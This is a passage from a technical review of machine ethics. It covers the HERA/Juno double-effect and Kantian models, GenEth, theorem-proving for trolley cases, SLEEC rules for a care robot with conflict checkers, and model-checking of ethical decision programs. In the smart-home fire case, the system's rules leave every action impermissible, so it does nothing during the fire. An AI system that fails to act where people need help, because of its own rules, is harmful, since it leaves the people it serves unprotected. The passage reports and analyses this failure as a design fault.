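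Juno can also use a Kantian test, which *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) added to HERA. Kant held that nobody should be treated merely as a means. The program therefore requires the goal itself to benefit anyone affected by a step towards it. Suppose noisy children would be quiet if the house turned on their games console. The utilitarian version turns it on whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian version turns it on only if the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from those.

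The Kantian test only rules actions out. On a quiet evening, it permits both turning on the lights and evacuating the house, and does not rank them. Dennis and colleagues therefore used the utilitarian test to choose among the permitted actions, so on such an evening the utilitarian test in practice decides what the "Kantian" house does.

### The house that would not evacuate

Juno's developers also gave a smart home the doctrine of double effect, and it failed in a way they had not expected. Dennis and Fisher published a simplified version of the case in their 2024 paper. There is a fire, it is dark, and the house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The mechanisms look like common sense:

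- lights_on := turn_lights_on
- people_can_see := lights_on OR daylight
- people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt AND people_can_see
- people_are_safe := people_leave_house OR NOT danger_in_house

Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The model lists two intentions: the house turns on the lights so that they will be on, and attempts an evacuation so that people will leave.

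The obvious choice is to do both. The table shows whether this choice meets the five conditions. Any unlisted utility is counted as zero. The printed model has no mechanism by which the fire endangers the house, so that danger is assumed.

| Condition | Lights and evacuation together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action's own utility is at least zero | Neither action has a listed utility | Pass |
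| 2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least zero | "Lights on" is intended and has −1 | Fail |
| 3. Some intended consequence has a utility above zero | "Lights on" has −1, "people leave" has 0 | Fail |
| 4. No negative consequence is a means to a positive one | Without the lights, people could not see, leave or be safe | Fail |
| 5. The utilities of all consequences add up to more than zero | −1 + 10 = 9 | Pass |

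(The formula printed for condition 2 requires a utility strictly above zero, though the accompanying text says "greater than or equal to". "Lights on" fails either way.)

The other options fail too. Evacuating in the dark gets nobody out, so its total is 0 and it fails condition 5. Turning on only the lights totals −1, and doing neither totals 0. Since no action is permissible, Juno defaults to doing nothing during the fire. Under a utilitarian test on the same model, Juno would turn on the lights and evacuate, because that option has the highest total, 9.

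Dennis and Fisher attribute the refusal to condition 4. They had not fully understood that even a trivial bad effect becomes unacceptable if it is a means to something good. The failures of conditions 2 and 3 follow from the printed model, though condition 3 may fail only because of the simplification, since the list of intentions omits safety.

The program applied the doctrine correctly, so this was not a failure of decision correctness. The fault would also have been hard to catch by showing the model to the residents, because each line is reasonable and someone could approve them all without noticing what they imply together. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that approval by the people affected is not enough to make such a system correct.

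The Juno team could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards modelling electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, and moving the −1 to it. The example model in the 2021 paper already has this form. Using electricity doesn't help anyone escape, so it is a side effect, and condition 4 holds. Condition 2 also holds as worded, because "lights on" now has a utility of zero. Condition 3 still fails until someone lists safety as an intended result of the evacuation.

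The repair gives the right answer for the fire, but the same change would excuse the lie to Mr Smith. A programmer could give the false belief a utility of zero and move its −1 to a new consequence, "Mr Smith is wronged". This wrong doesn't make him exercise, so it counts as a side effect. The intended result, his health, is worth 5, so the total is still 4, and all five conditions hold even though the lie itself hasn't changed. The change is legitimate for electricity and suspicious for deception, but the formal conditions don't distinguish the two cases, so the modeller must judge whether it is justified.

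### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

Another approach is to collect judgements about particular cases and have a program find a principle that fits them. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) does this through a dialogue with ethicists. In one example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. The ethicist names the features that matter: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. For each case, the ethicist scores both options on these features and says which is better.

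GenEth subtracts the worse option's scores from the better option's. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the new lane is clear. The car should leave the driver alone, which scores 2 points higher than taking control on autonomy and the same on everything else. In the second case, the driver is drifting in and out of the lane for no visible reason. The car should take control, which scores 2 points higher on staying in lane and 2 points lower on autonomy.

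The learning method is *inductive logic programming*, which searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. GenEth makes the negative examples by swapping the two options in each case. It starts with a principle so loose that every option counts as at least as good as every other, then raises the minimum scores until the negative examples no longer fit. If this also shuts out a positive example, it adds an alternative clause. After the first two cases, one option is preferable to another if

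(lane ≥ −1 AND autonomy ≥ −1) OR lane ≥ 1

where each name stands for the difference between the two options on that feature. The driver who avoids the object satisfies the first clause, and taking control from the drifting driver satisfies the second.

If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth asks for a missing feature or a finer scale. After six cases, its principle has five clauses, any one of which is enough:

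- lane ≥ 1
- collision prevention ≥ 1
- harm prevention ≥ 1
- speed limit ≥ 1 AND harm prevention ≥ −1
- lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm prevention all ≥ −1

People can read this principle and trace each clause back to the cases that produced it. It fits all six verdicts, but it can give badly wrong answers in other cases. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would keep the car in lane and hit the pedestrian. Taking control satisfies the first clause because it is better for staying in lane, while leaving the driver alone satisfies the third because it is better for preventing harm. Each option therefore counts as at least as good as the other, and GenEth treats them as equal.

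Anderson and Anderson accept that so few cases cannot cover everything a driving system might do, and they expect further cases to refine the principle. Entering the pedestrian case would expose this fault, but somebody has to think of that case first, and GenEth guarantees agreement only with the verdicts it has been given. Those verdicts, the features and the scores are all matters of judgement. Anderson and Anderson would restrict machines to decisions on which ethicists agree, and they compared GenEth's answers with those of ethicists.

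The team later used a learned principle to control simulated NAO robots. According to Dennis and Fisher, each robot chose among six actions, such as charging itself or reminding a patient to take medication, by comparing them on eight features. These included "maximise good" and "maintain readiness", the latter of which mostly meant keeping the battery charged. It is hard to see how a robot would score "maximise good" as reliably as "maintain readiness".

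### Proving that an action is permissible

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses the same doctrine as HERA but expresses it in a much richer logic, the *deontic cognitive event calculus*, which can describe what agents know, believe, intend and ought to do. Ordinary logic handles such statements badly. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of a knife is the killer, and the owner is Moe. Ordinary logic allows equals to replace equals, so it would follow that the detective knows Moe is the killer, even if she does not know who owns the knife.

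The program takes as input axioms about the world, a description of the situation, the agent's obligations, a utility for each effect and a threshold for how far the good must outweigh the harm. A theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of a statement from axioms, then checks the doctrine's conditions and reports whether the action meets each one.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two versions of the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in ethics. A runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can divert it to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing the third person in front of it. Each death had a utility of −1, and the threshold was 0.5. The program permitted the diversion and rejected the push.

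The verdicts differed only because of the condition about means. To test it, the program deletes every statement that mentions the person who would be harmed and checks whether the other two would still survive. Diverting the trolley would save them even if the side track were empty, so the death of the person there is a side effect. The push uses a person as a means, because the trolley would keep going if there were nobody to push. Each scenario needed fewer than 40 formulas, and no reported step took much more than a second.

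Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their deletion test is far from perfect. If someone breaks a window with a bat, the window is part of both the cause and the effect, so deleting it removes the effect for the wrong reason. They also gave the program the obligation to save the two people, from which it derived its intention. They write that the agent would ideally derive the obligation itself from more basic premises. They left out one condition, that the agent would rather not have to perform the action, because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would want in other circumstances.

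The same checks could in principle apply to software built in other ways, but only if its intentions are accessible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Its action violates the doctrine even though the two cars behave identically. Engineers can read a planning program's goal because it is explicit. If a system reveals only its inputs and outputs, they cannot verify that it complies, and if they ask it about its intentions, they have to trust its answer.

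Reasoning in the richer logic is also slower and less certain to reach an answer. A HERA model has a fixed number of true-or-false variables, so checking it always finishes. No procedure can settle every question in a logic this expressive, and a search for a proof may never end. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, note that researchers have used the same logic to model virtue ethics and weakness of will, and sketch an algorithm for automating more of its proofs.

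### Choices that formal logic leaves open

In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) formalised utilitarian, duty-based and double-effect reasoning to find out where personal judgement enters. Their test case is a military drone sent to destroy a launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before it gets there, a missile heads for a supply shed near civilians. The drone can either block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed, or continue its mission and let the civilians come to harm.

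The utilitarian version gave no answer until the researchers ranked human lives above goods, after which its output was that the drone should block the missile. The duty-based version permitted both options because the researchers had labelled both as good. Double effect forbade blocking the missile, since the destruction of the drone would be the means of saving the civilians. The same problem arose in the smart-home example, where the harm was a small electricity bill rather than the loss of an expensive machine. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether a machine shouldn't be expected to sacrifice itself when a human life is at risk.

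Whether double effect permitted the drone to continue its mission depended on how the researchers formalised proportionality. The doctrine requires the harm to be proportionate to the benefit, but this case had three benefits: an undamaged drone, a completed mission and a safe factory. The researchers assumed that harm to the civilians was proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. If each harm must be proportionate to at least one benefit, saving the factory is enough and the drone may continue. If each benefit must have a harm proportionate to it, the undamaged drone fails the test and the drone may not continue. Few people who approved the rule "the harm must be proportionate" would realise that it leaves this choice open.

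Bonnemains and colleagues say that selecting facts, assigning the labels "good" and "bad", ordering preferences and judging proportionality are also subjective choices. They think formal methods help here, because writing everything down shows exactly where each judgement is made. This applies even to simple designs, such as the ranked list of principles that Dennis, Fisher and others gave an uncrewed aircraft.

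The logic used to encode an ethical theory can itself contain disputed judgements. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a logic for Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. Its definition of a causal law lets a failure to act count as a cause, though philosophers still dispute whether it can be one. Designers' judgements can also affect systems that leave the values to users. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026), users rank the ethical preferences that a service robot should follow, but the designers choose which preferences are available to rank. The researchers acknowledge that designers may unknowingly build in their own ethics when they make this choice, and recommend involving ethicists or groups of users in it.

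## How are rules collected from stakeholders and checked for conflicts?

Beverley Townsend of York Law School and colleagues published a method in 2022 in which people from several professions work out a robot's rules together. These are SLEEC rules, like the home robot's fall and fire rules. Researchers at the universities of York and Toronto have since added software that searches the rules for contradictions.

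### From a principle to a rule

Calinescu and colleagues use that robot, called ALMI, to explain the whole process. The team first lists what the robot can perceive and do. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define two uses for ALMI: helping someone cook a simple pasta dish, and calling for help after a fall or a fire. Some capabilities raise ethical questions, as a camera does for privacy, while others are needed to meet a duty. For example, a robot that can tell someone is unwell should also be able to alert a carer.

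The stakeholders then choose principles, such as respect for autonomy, and look for a *proxy* for each one, meaning something more concrete that captures the principle and that the robot can detect or do. For autonomy in an emergency, the proxy is assent, and the matching capability is recognising from the person's voice whether they agree to a call. Finally, the stakeholders write rules for when the robot should use each capability, and add exceptions. If they can't find rules and capabilities that fit together, Calinescu and colleagues say the project should stop, and they consider stopping a good outcome.

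Choosing the proxy is a large ethical decision. A resident might care more about whom the robot calls than whether it calls, which assent to an emergency call doesn't capture. The later checks test only the proxy, so they cannot reveal that it was a poor substitute for the principle.

These are three of ALMI's rules, with the repaired version of the third:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
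| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | User is occupied: remind later |
| R2 | Smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | – |
| R3 | Person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | Person does not assent: no call for 4 minutes |
| R3′ | Person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | Person is responsive and does not assent: no call for 1 minute |

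### What "unless" means

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, define the language for these rules. It distinguishes *events*, which happen at a moment, from *measures*, which are values the robot can look up, such as whether the person assents. A rule has this form, with optional parts in brackets:

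when event [and condition] then response [within time] [otherwise fallback]
unless condition [then other response]

The fallback applies when the robot misses a deadline. In one example, a firefighting drone that starts filming near a person must sound an alarm within two seconds. If it doesn't, it must fly home. A response can also ban an action, but the ban needs a time limit so that it isn't permanent.

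Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists helped design the language. They strongly preferred "unless" to a programmer's "if-then-else", mainly because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read, but "unless" is less precise than it looks.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, warn against reading "unless" as an exclusive "or", in which exactly one of the two parts is true. On that reading, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that she never attends when she is in Rome. But a speaker could add that Ana might join remotely from Rome without contradicting the first sentence. The first sentence therefore means only that Ana attends if she is not in Rome, which is logically equivalent to an inclusive "or", in which both parts may be true.

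So a bare "unless" cancels a duty but doesn't forbid anything. If a robot must open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, it is still free to open them on an undressed user. To prevent this, a rule has to specify what happens instead. Troquard and colleagues define "A unless B, in which case C" as two statements: if B is false then A, and if B is true then C. Swapping A and B makes no difference to an inclusive "or", but it changes the meaning of this longer form. Their full curtain rule, which also has an exception for highly distressed users, becomes:

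- asked AND dressed → open
- asked AND NOT dressed AND NOT highly distressed → do not open, and explain why
- asked AND NOT dressed AND highly distressed → open

Standard logic software can work out the robot's duties from these lines. However, the translation has no deadlines, and it treats "must open" and "must not open" as separate variables. If one rule required opening and another forbade it, the software would report no contradiction unless someone added a formula excluding that combination.

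Stacked exceptions cause another difficulty. Getir Yaman and colleagues give this rule for the drone:

when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
unless personNearby then GoHome
unless temperature > 35

In their language, the last exception whose condition is true decides the response. Troquard and colleagues nest the exceptions instead, so the second one counts only if the first is true. The two readings agree in three of the four possible cases:

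| Person nearby | Above 35 °C | Last true exception decides | Nested exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound alarm | Sound alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home | Go home |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| No | Yes | Nothing required | Sound alarm |

Getir Yaman and colleagues intended the first reading, because they treat high temperature as a sign of fire, which justifies unrestricted filming. Troquard and colleagues mention in a footnote that other groupings are possible. Their curtain example would not have exposed the difference, because the curtains open on either reading when the user is dressed and highly distressed. Stakeholders could therefore approve a rule in plain English while the software applied a different one.

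### When the fire rule meets the fall rule

The conflict between ALMI's fire and fall rules depends entirely on timing. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define "within" as a time window that includes both its endpoints. Suppose a person falls at minute 0 and refuses help. R3 then forbids a call from minute 0 to minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute a, R2 requires a call between minute a and minute a + 2. The robot cannot obey both rules if the second window lies entirely inside the first:

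0 ≤ a and a + 2 ≤ 4, so 0 ≤ a ≤ 2

The rules therefore conflict if the alarm sounds within two minutes after the fall. Calinescu and colleagues give three minutes in their discussion, but that doesn't follow from the rules as printed. If the alarm sounded at minute 2.5, the robot could wait until just after minute 4 and still call before the deadline at minute 4.5.

The one-minute ban in R3′ removes the conflict when the alarm follows the fall, because a two-minute window cannot fit inside the ban. Any ban shorter than two minutes would also work.

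The repair does not cover every case in which the alarm comes first. Suppose the robot has not called 90 seconds after the alarm sounds, and the person then falls and refuses help. R2 leaves 30 seconds for the call, but R3′ forbids it for 60. The same thing happens whenever the alarm sounds between one and two minutes before the fall and the robot has not yet called. This is still a conflict by Feng and colleagues' definition, because the robot has not broken a rule but can no longer avoid breaking one. A robot that called as soon as it could would avoid the problem. A more direct repair would be to add another exception that lifts the ban while the smoke alarm is sounding.

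Calinescu and colleagues write that R3 has another fault, which is that the robot could never call for an unresponsive person. As printed, however, R3 bans the call for only four minutes, so a later call would be allowed but not required. R3′ restores the duty to call.

Both versions also assume that the robot knows at the moment of the fall whether the person assents. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, a rule's conditions are evaluated when its trigger occurs, and Getir Yaman and colleagues describe a measure as a query whose answer is always immediately available. But a real robot has to ask and wait. If the software stores "no answer yet" as "does not assent", the exception applies even if a conscious person says yes ten seconds later, and R3′ then forbids the call for a minute and never requires one.

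### Two ways to search for faults

*Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) presents SLEEC-TK, an editor and checker for these rules. It translates the rules into tock-CSP, a *process algebra* (a mathematical notation for systems that interact through events). An event called "tock" marks each unit of time. The model checker FDR then compares the rules in pairs. A conflict can appear as a deadlock, in which the robot has reached the deadline for making a call that another rule forbids. FDR also finds redundant rules, which the robot automatically obeys whenever it obeys another rule.

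Checking rules in pairs can miss conflicts that arise only among three or more. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives an abstract example in which event A must lead to B within five hours, B must lead to C within five hours, and A rules out C for ten hours. If B and C are the robot's own actions, then once A happens the robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three. For instance, it can obey the last two by never doing B.

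LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool Feng, Townsend and colleagues developed, examines the rules together. It translates each rule into a logical formula about events and their times. A second program then determines whether any timeline of events could satisfy all the formulas at once. By adding different statements to the rules, the tool can test for different faults:

| Fault | What the tool adds | Result that reveals the fault |
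|---|---|---|
| Triggering a rule always leads to a violation | The rule's trigger occurs | No timeline fits |
| A rule is redundant | A violation of that rule, with the rule itself removed | No timeline fits |
| The rules are over-restrictive | Something the robot should be able to do | No timeline fits |
| The rules are insufficient | Something that should never happen | A timeline fits |

R1 is an example of insufficiency. If the user is occupied at mealtime, the robot must "remind later", but none of the three original rules says when. If a stakeholder adds the concern "an occupied user hears nothing about the meal for two hours", the tool could find a timeline in which this happens even though the robot obeys all three rules. A person has to think of the concern first, and also of the purposes used to test for over-restrictiveness. For example, R3 fails such a test only if someone specifies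 that the robot must be able to call within four minutes for a person who doesn't assent.

Conflicts that arise only after a particular history, such as an alarm followed by a fall, are harder to find because the tool has to identify a history after which every continuation breaks a rule. As a shortcut, Feng and colleagues look for a moment when a rule is triggered while its required response is already blocked. They prove that every conflict found this way is real, but the method misses a class of conflicts in which no response is blocked at the start.

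### What the tools found

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on 233 rules for nine systems, including ALMI, a forest-protection drone and a hospital triage system. The rules were written by eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist. They reviewed the rules by hand and agreed on them, but the analysis then identified 62 faults, about one for every four rules. This is good evidence that careful reading is not enough to find the faults in a set of rules. The eight also co-authored the paper, but did not help develop the method. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, report only 40 faults in what appear to be the same 233 rules, and do not explain the difference.

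Kolyakov and colleagues also improved the tool's fault reports, which had listed the value of every measure at every moment. The new reports on conflicts leave out more than 80% of these values. In a trial, a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved faults faster with the new version. But each person used the two versions on different systems, and the new version also added autocomplete, so the trial doesn't show how much the shorter reports helped.

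Both checkers treat capabilities as unrelated symbols unless someone specifies how they are related. Feng, Marsso and colleagues give the example of two rules that apply when a battery is low, one that mutes notifications and another that sends the user a warning. A person can see the contradiction, but the software can't detect it without the information that muting prevents a warning. Someone must likewise specify that only a responsive person can assent, which matters a great deal for R3.

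To supply it, they asked a large language model to suggest relations between capabilities, filtered out logically inconsistent suggestions, and showed the rest to the stakeholders. For the same nine systems, the model suggested 103 relations, and most of the stakeholders accepted 53. Adding the accepted relations revealed 13 new faults, all of which the stakeholders considered relevant. Six were rules that always led to a violation when triggered, and the other seven were redundancies. Human review was essential because about half the suggestions were wrong, though models newer than GPT-4, which this 2024 work used, might do better.

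The same paper compares ways of collecting rules. A philosopher and a psychologist, working without guidance, wrote 19 rules for a health-monitoring app, none of which conflicted. A lawyer and a doctor systematically went through every capability of a robot for people with dementia and wrote 57 rules, with 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. The smaller set may have been free of conflicts partly because it covered less. When both groups combined the systematic approach with the tools, they finished with 28 and 26 rules and resolved all the faults, but took at least twice as long as the systematic approach without tools.

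Language models can also explain a fault once a checker has found it. FDR's raw output is a list of events and tocks, which means little to a lawyer. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents a tool that gives a language model this output, the rules and a description of the robot. The model describes the conflict in ordinary language and suggests two repairs. In a small trial, two groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to fix four planted faults. With the model's help, one group fixed all four in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25; without it, each group fixed only two.

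The groups always used the model first, so tiredness might explain part of the gap. They also worked on a different robot in each condition. They found the explanations useful but had some trouble with incorrect syntax. The trial measured whether the conflicts disappeared, not whether the new rules were good. For example, deleting the fall rule would also end its conflict with the fire rule.

### Checking a robot's design against the rules

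Once the rules are consistent, engineers can check whether the design of a robot's software follows them before writing the final version. They describe the design in RoboChart, a diagram language that represents control software as states, transitions and time limits. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the notation already used for the rules, and FDR checks whether the design can do anything the rules forbid. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP because it supports both this check and comparing rules with each other. The check doesn't require the robot to obtain its information in a particular way. For example, a rule about temperature doesn't require a thermometer if the robot can get the reading from another source.

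This check exposed the ALMI design that put current tasks ahead of emergencies. The counterexample is a sequence of events and tocks, with each tock standing for one minute. Five tocks separate the fall from the call, and three of them pass before the robot abandons its errand, so the engineers can see where the delay occurred. They should next check whether a smoke alarm also has to wait for the errand, because those three minutes alone would exceed R2's limit of two.

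If the tool finds no counterexample for a revised design, the engineers have shown that their model of the design obeys the rules. Existing tools can generate code from the model, but the modelled delays, such as the three minutes before the robot abandons its errand, may not match those of a real robot, which could take longer to put down a pan. The methods described so far can therefore show only that the rules are consistent and that a model of the design obeys them.

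Errors can also arise when the rules are turned into software. Calinescu and colleagues suggest building the rules into guardrails that constrain the robot while it runs, as *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* also does. Calinescu and colleagues say the guardrail for R3′ should block an emergency call unless the person assents or a more urgent trigger, such as a smoke alarm, applies. This gives fire a priority that the printed rules lack. But it omits the condition that the person is responsive, so a guardrail built literally from this description would again stop the robot from calling for help when the person is unconscious.

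### Terms that are matters of degree

The rules treat "dressed" and "highly distressed" as either true or false, but both are matters of degree. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. It also replaces "unless" with "if-then-else", which the SLEEC language's stakeholders had found harder to read.

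In their version of the curtain rule, the user gives each type of clothing a score and sets a threshold for being dressed. With a threshold of 0.8, a T-shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) count as dressed, while one sock and a hat (0.23 together) do not. For distress, the software combines the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature into a weighted average of three levels: low (0.2), medium (0.5) and high (0.8). A request from an undressed user to open the curtains is granted if the result is above 0.6.

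In the worked example, the score is 0.635, so the curtains open. Assadi and Inverardi call this high distress, although the score is closer to medium (0.5) than to high (0.8). If only these two levels contributed, the weight w on "high" would satisfy 0.5(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.635, which gives w = 0.45. With a threshold of 0.65, the midpoint between medium and high, the curtains would stay closed.

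## What does a model checker prove about an ethical decision program?

Consistent rules achieve nothing if the robot's program doesn't follow them. Much of the evidence on whether programs follow their rules (decision correctness) comes from Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their co-authors. In papers from 2015, 2016 and 2019, they used a model checker to examine every choice that three ethical decision programs could make.

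All three verifications used MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages), whose two main parts are a Java toolkit for running BDI agents and AJPF, a model checker adapted from Java Pathfinder, which checks Java programs. AJPF runs the agent until the agent needs outside information, supplies one possible input and lets it continue. When the agent finishes or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined, AJPF returns to the last input and tries a different one, until none are left. Because AJPF executes the agent itself, its results apply to the actual program, provided that the program was written for this toolkit. The programs on the e-puck and NAO robots were in Python, which AJPF cannot run.

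### A rescue on a five-by-five grid

To check the e-puck robots' consequence engine, Dennis and colleagues therefore wrote a new version. It has a list of actors in order of priority, with humans before robots, and a number for the severity of each outcome. For a set of actions A and an actor h, it keeps only the actions that are least bad for h:

keep(h, A) = {a in A : S(h, a) ≤ S(h, a′) for every a′ in A}

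Here S(h, a) is the total severity, for h, of everything that action a is predicted to cause. The engine filters the actions for humans first, then filters the remaining ones for robots. The robot then takes the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

A model checker needs a finite world, so the team replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares and put the hole in the middle. The robot and two humans start along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, while each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

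With AJPF, the team proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall, because in some states the hole lies between the robot and a human who is about to step into it. The robot would fall in before it reached the human.

They then proved a weaker property, which for human 1 can be written as:

□((B danger₁ ∧ B path₁) → □¬B fallen₁)

The team proved that whenever the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never later believes that human 1 has fallen. They proved the same for human 2, which they had not necessarily expected, because the robot should have to abandon one of the humans if both step towards the hole at once.

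The proof succeeded because of the grid's layout. The robot always moved first to the same far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. Whenever both humans then moved together, the hole was between the robot and human 2, so the robot had no safe path and the property held whatever it did. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the robot can save two people.

The team also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, human 1 never falls into the hole and human 2 falls with a probability of 0.71875, so at least one human always stays out and both do about 28% of the time. The corresponding figures for the e-pucks were 58% and 9%, so the probabilities, though exact for the model's grid, were poor predictions for the arena. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, which the robot can cross in a single step.

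To avoid depending on any such world, they next tested the engine alone. It had to choose among four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a human falls, the robot falls, a human collides with something, or the robot does. That gives 16 possibilities for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 altogether. The main result was:

□(selected(a₁) ∧ humanFalls(a₁) → humanFalls(a₂) ∧ humanFalls(a₃) ∧ humanFalls(a₄))

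So if the engine selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole, every alternative would do so too. A second result is that if the engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole, every alternative would put the robot or a human in the hole, or involve a human in a collision.

The second property is weaker than the engine's rule. Suppose a₁ makes a human collide and also puts the robot in the hole, while the other three actions only make a human collide. The rule excludes a₁, since the others are just as good for the human and better for the robot. But a faulty engine that selected a₁ would still pass the check, because every alternative also makes a human collide. The engine as defined does not have this fault.

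### An aircraft choosing where to land

The second verification concerned an uncrewed aircraft. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) assumed that the aircraft's normal operation was already ethical. The BDI agent that controls the aircraft consults its ethical principles only when something unexpected happens and other software proposes new plans.

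They write Eφ for "φ is an ethical principle in force". For an emergency landing, the principles are not to harm people (f₁), animals (f₂), the aircraft itself (f₃) or property (f₄), with this ranking:

Ef₄ > Ef₃ > Ef₂ > Ef₁

A principle further to the left is less serious to violate, so damage to property is the least serious and harm to people the most. In their 2024 paper, Dennis and Fisher list the four landing plans:

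| Landing site | Principle at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field containing people | Do not harm people |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Empty field | None |

AJPF tried every combination of available plans, so the team could confirm, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. They proved that the agent carries out the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". It never knowingly chooses an unethical plan when it has an ethical one, and if every plan violates a principle, it chooses the least unethical one.

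The proof therefore still holds if the agent lands in a field where the cameras have missed a group of walkers. The road and the field with power lines rank as equally bad, so the agent may choose either.

The team wrote this agent in a language made for the toolkit, so AJPF could check the program directly. But the program did not control an actual aircraft. Bremner and colleagues, including Dennis and Fisher, later described the system as entirely hypothetical and set out to verify one that controlled a real robot.

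### Asimov's laws with two tasks, then three

Their NAO robot compares possible tasks two at a time, applying Asimov's laws in order, so the properties they checked also concern pairs of tasks. H(x, y) means that task x is better than task y for the human's safety, O(x, y) that x better carries out the human's order, and R(x, y) that x is better for the robot's safety. In each case, the robot's thresholds determine whether a difference is large enough to count.

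| Law | If the program chooses t₁, then | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t₂ is not better for the human's safety | □(chosen(t₁) → ¬H(t₂, t₁)) |
| 2 | t₂ is better for the order only if t₁ is better for the human | □(chosen(t₁) ∧ O(t₂, t₁) → H(t₁, t₂)) |
| 3 | t₂ is better for the robot only if t₁ is better for the human or the order | □(chosen(t₁) ∧ R(t₂, t₁) → H(t₁, t₂) ∨ O(t₁, t₂)) |

(The symbols follow the paper's explanations in words, which two of its printed formulas do not match.)

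Together, the three properties require exactly that t₂ does not beat t₁ under the ranked laws. They do not cover the two extra rules for breaking ties, which compare waiting times and walking distances.

AJPF supplied every possible result of the comparisons. With two tasks, each law's comparison has three possible results: t₁ is better, t₂ is better, or they tie. Waiting time and walking distance each have two possible results, and the human either is or is not close to danger. That makes 3³ × 2² × 2 = 216 combinations. Each property took less than a minute to verify in a model with 1,192 states.

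With a third task, there are three pairs to compare instead of one. The same calculation gives (3³ × 2²)³ × 2 = 2,519,424 combinations, and the researchers stopped the verification after a week. Every additional input multiplies the number of cases to explore, a problem known as *state explosion*.

Many of the combinations are impossible in practice. For instance, t₁ cannot be safer than t₂, and t₂ safer than t₃, if t₃ is also safer than t₁. Such cycles were also behind the most informative failure of the verification. The researchers had asked whether the program always chooses something in the end:

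◇(chosen(t₁) ∨ chosen(t₂) ∨ chosen(t₃))

AJPF quickly found a counterexample. In a cycle, no task beats both of the others, so the program chooses none. The properties for the three laws could not have exposed this problem. They apply only if the program makes a choice, so a program that never chose a task would satisfy all three.

The researchers therefore told the checker to assume that the comparisons never form a cycle. This reduced the search enough to verify every property for three tasks. Checking each law took 64 to 77 hours on a desktop computer, in a model with 1,708,076 states, and checking the property that a choice is eventually made took about three days.

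The assumption is reasonable for this program. If any value for the human's distance from danger that exceeds the threshold is replaced with the threshold itself, one task beats another exactly when its number is larger, and larger-than comparisons cannot form a cycle. Comparing tasks on several such numbers in a fixed order works like alphabetical order, which also has no cycles. Bremner and colleagues provide their own informal proofs and also assume that no two tasks have the same value on any measure. Without this assumption, two tasks could tie on every measure, and the program might again choose neither.

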